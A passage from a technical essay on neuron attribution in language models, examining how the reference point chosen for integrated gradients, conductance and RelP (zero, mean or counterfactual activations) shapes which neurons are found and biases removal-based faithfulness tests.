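| One gradient, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

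Moving from means to counterfactual activations nearly halves the average error. The effect is largest on ARC Easy and almost absent on ARC Challenge, both sets of school science questions. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on this benchmark, but its average error ties with the single gradient's when rounded and is slightly higher before rounding, at 0.084 against 0.080.

As with GPT-2 small, the test itself favours the second row, because it also uses counterfactual activations.

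### Neurons for truth and for relevance

Other studies of neurons pay less attention to the reference. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that make a model prefer true answers in general. The researchers gave six instruction-tuned models, from 3 to 13 billion parameters, questions from TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer. For each neuron, they subtracted the integrated-gradients score for the false answer's probability from the score for the true answer's probability. They kept neurons that stood out on at least 40% of the questions, then checked them statistically on held-out questions.

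Since integrated gradients is linear in the output, subtracting the two scores is the same as attributing the difference between the two probabilities. This removes what a neuron contributes equally to both answers, but the result still depends on the reference. Li and colleagues define that reference as the neuron's activation on a baseline input, but they don't specify the input or test an alternative. Anyone trying to identify the same neurons would have to guess whether the input was padding, zero embeddings or a different question.

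Setting 37 selected neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random ones left it at 62.1%. The effect was smaller in other models. OLMo 2 7B lost only 1.4 points after 655 neurons were zeroed, but its original accuracy was 50.8%, barely better than guessing, so it had little room to fall. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered accuracy on other question sets in most cases. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.2% to 62.4%.

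The size of these drops is hard to interpret because it partly guided the selection of neurons. Li and colleagues adjusted the score threshold for each model until suppression noticeably reduced performance without destroying the model's ability to follow instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% to 25% of the maximum. The random control shows that the selected neurons matter more than random ones, but thresholds tuned to produce a drop can't give an unbiased estimate of its size.

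An older study, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* by Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), did compare references. It applied conductance to MonoBERT, a search model that reads a query and a passage together and judges whether the passage is relevant. They chose the baseline input by its effect on the output. Across 1,000 query-passage pairs, the probability of "relevant" minus that of "not relevant" averaged 1 on the original text. It fell to 0.67 when they replaced every embedding with zeros and to 0.21 when they replaced every token with padding. Changing only the query left it at 1. They chose the baseline with every token replaced by padding.

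These figures also determine the total that conductance divides up. If the output is the difference between the two probabilities, that total averages 0.79 from padding but only 0.33 from zero embeddings. Starting from zero embeddings leaves out most of the model's prediction, because the model already scores the zero input as fairly relevant.

Vast and colleagues repeated the experiments with a baseline from earlier work, apparently the zero embeddings. Their conclusions held, but removing neurons had less pronounced effects. With padding, the important neurons were concentrated in the last two layers, with a smaller group in layers 7 to 12. The other baseline made the smaller group more prominent and the final group less so. They report this in words, without figures, so we can't tell how many individual neurons changed places. Both hidden-layer baselines came from running an input through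 the model, so zero and mean activations remain untested.

Their removal test, like the one in *Truth Neurons*, sets neurons to zero. Removing the 1% of neurons that scored highest for the label "not relevant" on the MSMARCO search data reduced ranking quality on that dataset by 52%. Removing the top 1% for "relevant" reduced it by 9%, and removing random neurons had almost no effect.

### When the test shares the reference

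Removal tests like these compare references by scoring the neurons from each one, keeping the highest-scoring neurons, replacing the rest and checking which circuit preserves the output. The replacement values are themselves a reference, so the test is biased towards scores computed from that same reference.

Take an output that is the sum of three neurons. Neuron A is 5 on every prompt. Neuron B is 3 on this prompt, −1 on the counterfactual prompt and 1 on average. Neuron C is 1, 0 and −2, respectively. Each neuron's score is its distance from the reference, so A ranks first from zero, B from the counterfactual activations and C from the mean. Now keep one neuron and replace the other two:

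| Neuron kept | Others set to zero | Others set to counterfactual values | Others set to means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first from zero | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| B, first from counterfactual | 33% | 80% | 40% |
| C, first from mean | 11% | 20% | 60% |

The entries show the kept neuron's faithfulness. Each reference does best when it also supplies the replacement values. When the output is linear, a circuit's faithfulness equals the sum of its neurons' scores divided by the total over all neurons, with scores measured from the replacement values. If that total is positive, choosing the neurons with the highest scores therefore gives the most faithful circuit of that size. In a real network, interactions make this equality approximate, so the matching reference has an advantage but isn't guaranteed to do best.

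Much of the evidence comes from experiments that use the same reference for scoring and testing. Hanna and colleagues use the same corrupted prompts to score connections and to test circuits. They say they believe mean ablation would give similar results. The knowledge-neuron experiments use zero for both scoring and testing.

Using means for the test doesn't necessarily make it neutral either. Suppose the mean covers singular and plural versions of each sentence equally. For a given sentence, the mean then lies halfway between the original and counterfactual activations, so each neuron's distance from the mean is half its distance from the counterfactual. In a linear model, this halves every score without changing their order, so the test favours counterfactual references exactly as much as a counterfactual test does. The verb agreement tests by Arora and colleagues probably favour counterfactual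 references too, depending on which sentences went into their means. If so, the tests put circuits scored from zero at a disadvantage.

Using different references for scoring and testing also has a drawback. In the experiments on truth and relevance, the scores measure distance from the activations of some baseline input, while the test sets neurons to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 on both the actual and the baseline input gets no credit from layer integrated gradients, yet setting it to zero might do a lot of damage. Success on such a test is more impressive because the scores weren't measured from zero, but failure wouldn't show that they were wrong about the difference between the actual and baseline inputs.

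Some evidence suggests that the replacement value matters less than this argument implies. Li and Subramani scored components and neurons from counterfactual prompts in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, then removed the resulting circuits twice, once by replacing activations with zeros and once with means. They computed the means at each position from the task's counterfactual prompts. The accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with the integrated-gradients method and 0.80 with RelP, and it rose above 0.9 when they kept only neurons that recurred across more of the examples.

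That is reassuring about conclusions of the form "this circuit matters for this task", but it is weaker evidence about which reference to use. All the circuits came from counterfactual scores, so the experiment didn't test whether scores from zero do better when the test uses zeros. Also, removing a circuit replaces only a small part of the model, whereas a faithfulness test replaces nearly everything outside the circuit, so the choice of replacement values can affect a faithfulness test far more.

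### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison of references would use the same model, prompts, output and hidden layer, and change only b. The path should be a straight line in every case, because a zero or mean baseline usually has no curve to follow, and comparing conductance from padding with layer integrated gradients from zero would change both the path and the reference. The number of integration points should vary, with each reference getting as many as its scores need to stabilize, because a line from a zero residual stream needs points concentrated near its start.

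The same scores can also give different circuits, depending on whether researchers rank neurons by absolute or signed value and whether they average over prompts before ranking. They should not tune the selection threshold on the performance drop that the experiment will later report.

The next step would be to test each circuit under every replacement and fill in a table like the one for neurons A, B and C. If one reference did best in every column, its advantage would be very unlikely to come from the test. If each reference did best only under its matching replacement, the comparison would have measured the match between scoring and testing. The benchmark results for Llama fill only one column of this table. Arora and colleagues come closer, since they tested counterfactual and zero references under mean replacement and the zero reference under zero replacement as well, though to answer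 a different question.

Any change in the list of neurons also needs a point of comparison, since such lists are unstable even when the reference stays the same. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example and looked for those that recurred in at least half the examples of a task. The recurring neurons typically made up only 3.9% of a single example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. The scoring method also had a large effect, as their neuron circuits from integrated gradients and from RelP shared only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either. If a switch from zero to mean references replaced half of the top neurons, it would therefore mean little unless a fresh sample of prompts replaced far fewer.

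A researcher can make some of these comparisons without any replacement, by checking how much the token totals and the top neurons overlap between references and which tokens change sign. The best way to find out which reference reflects the mechanism correctly is to use a model whose circuit is already known. Mueller and colleagues used a small trained model whose circuit is known at the level of connections. A similar model with known neurons and a start-of-text marker that absorbs attention would test the cases in which the references disagree most.
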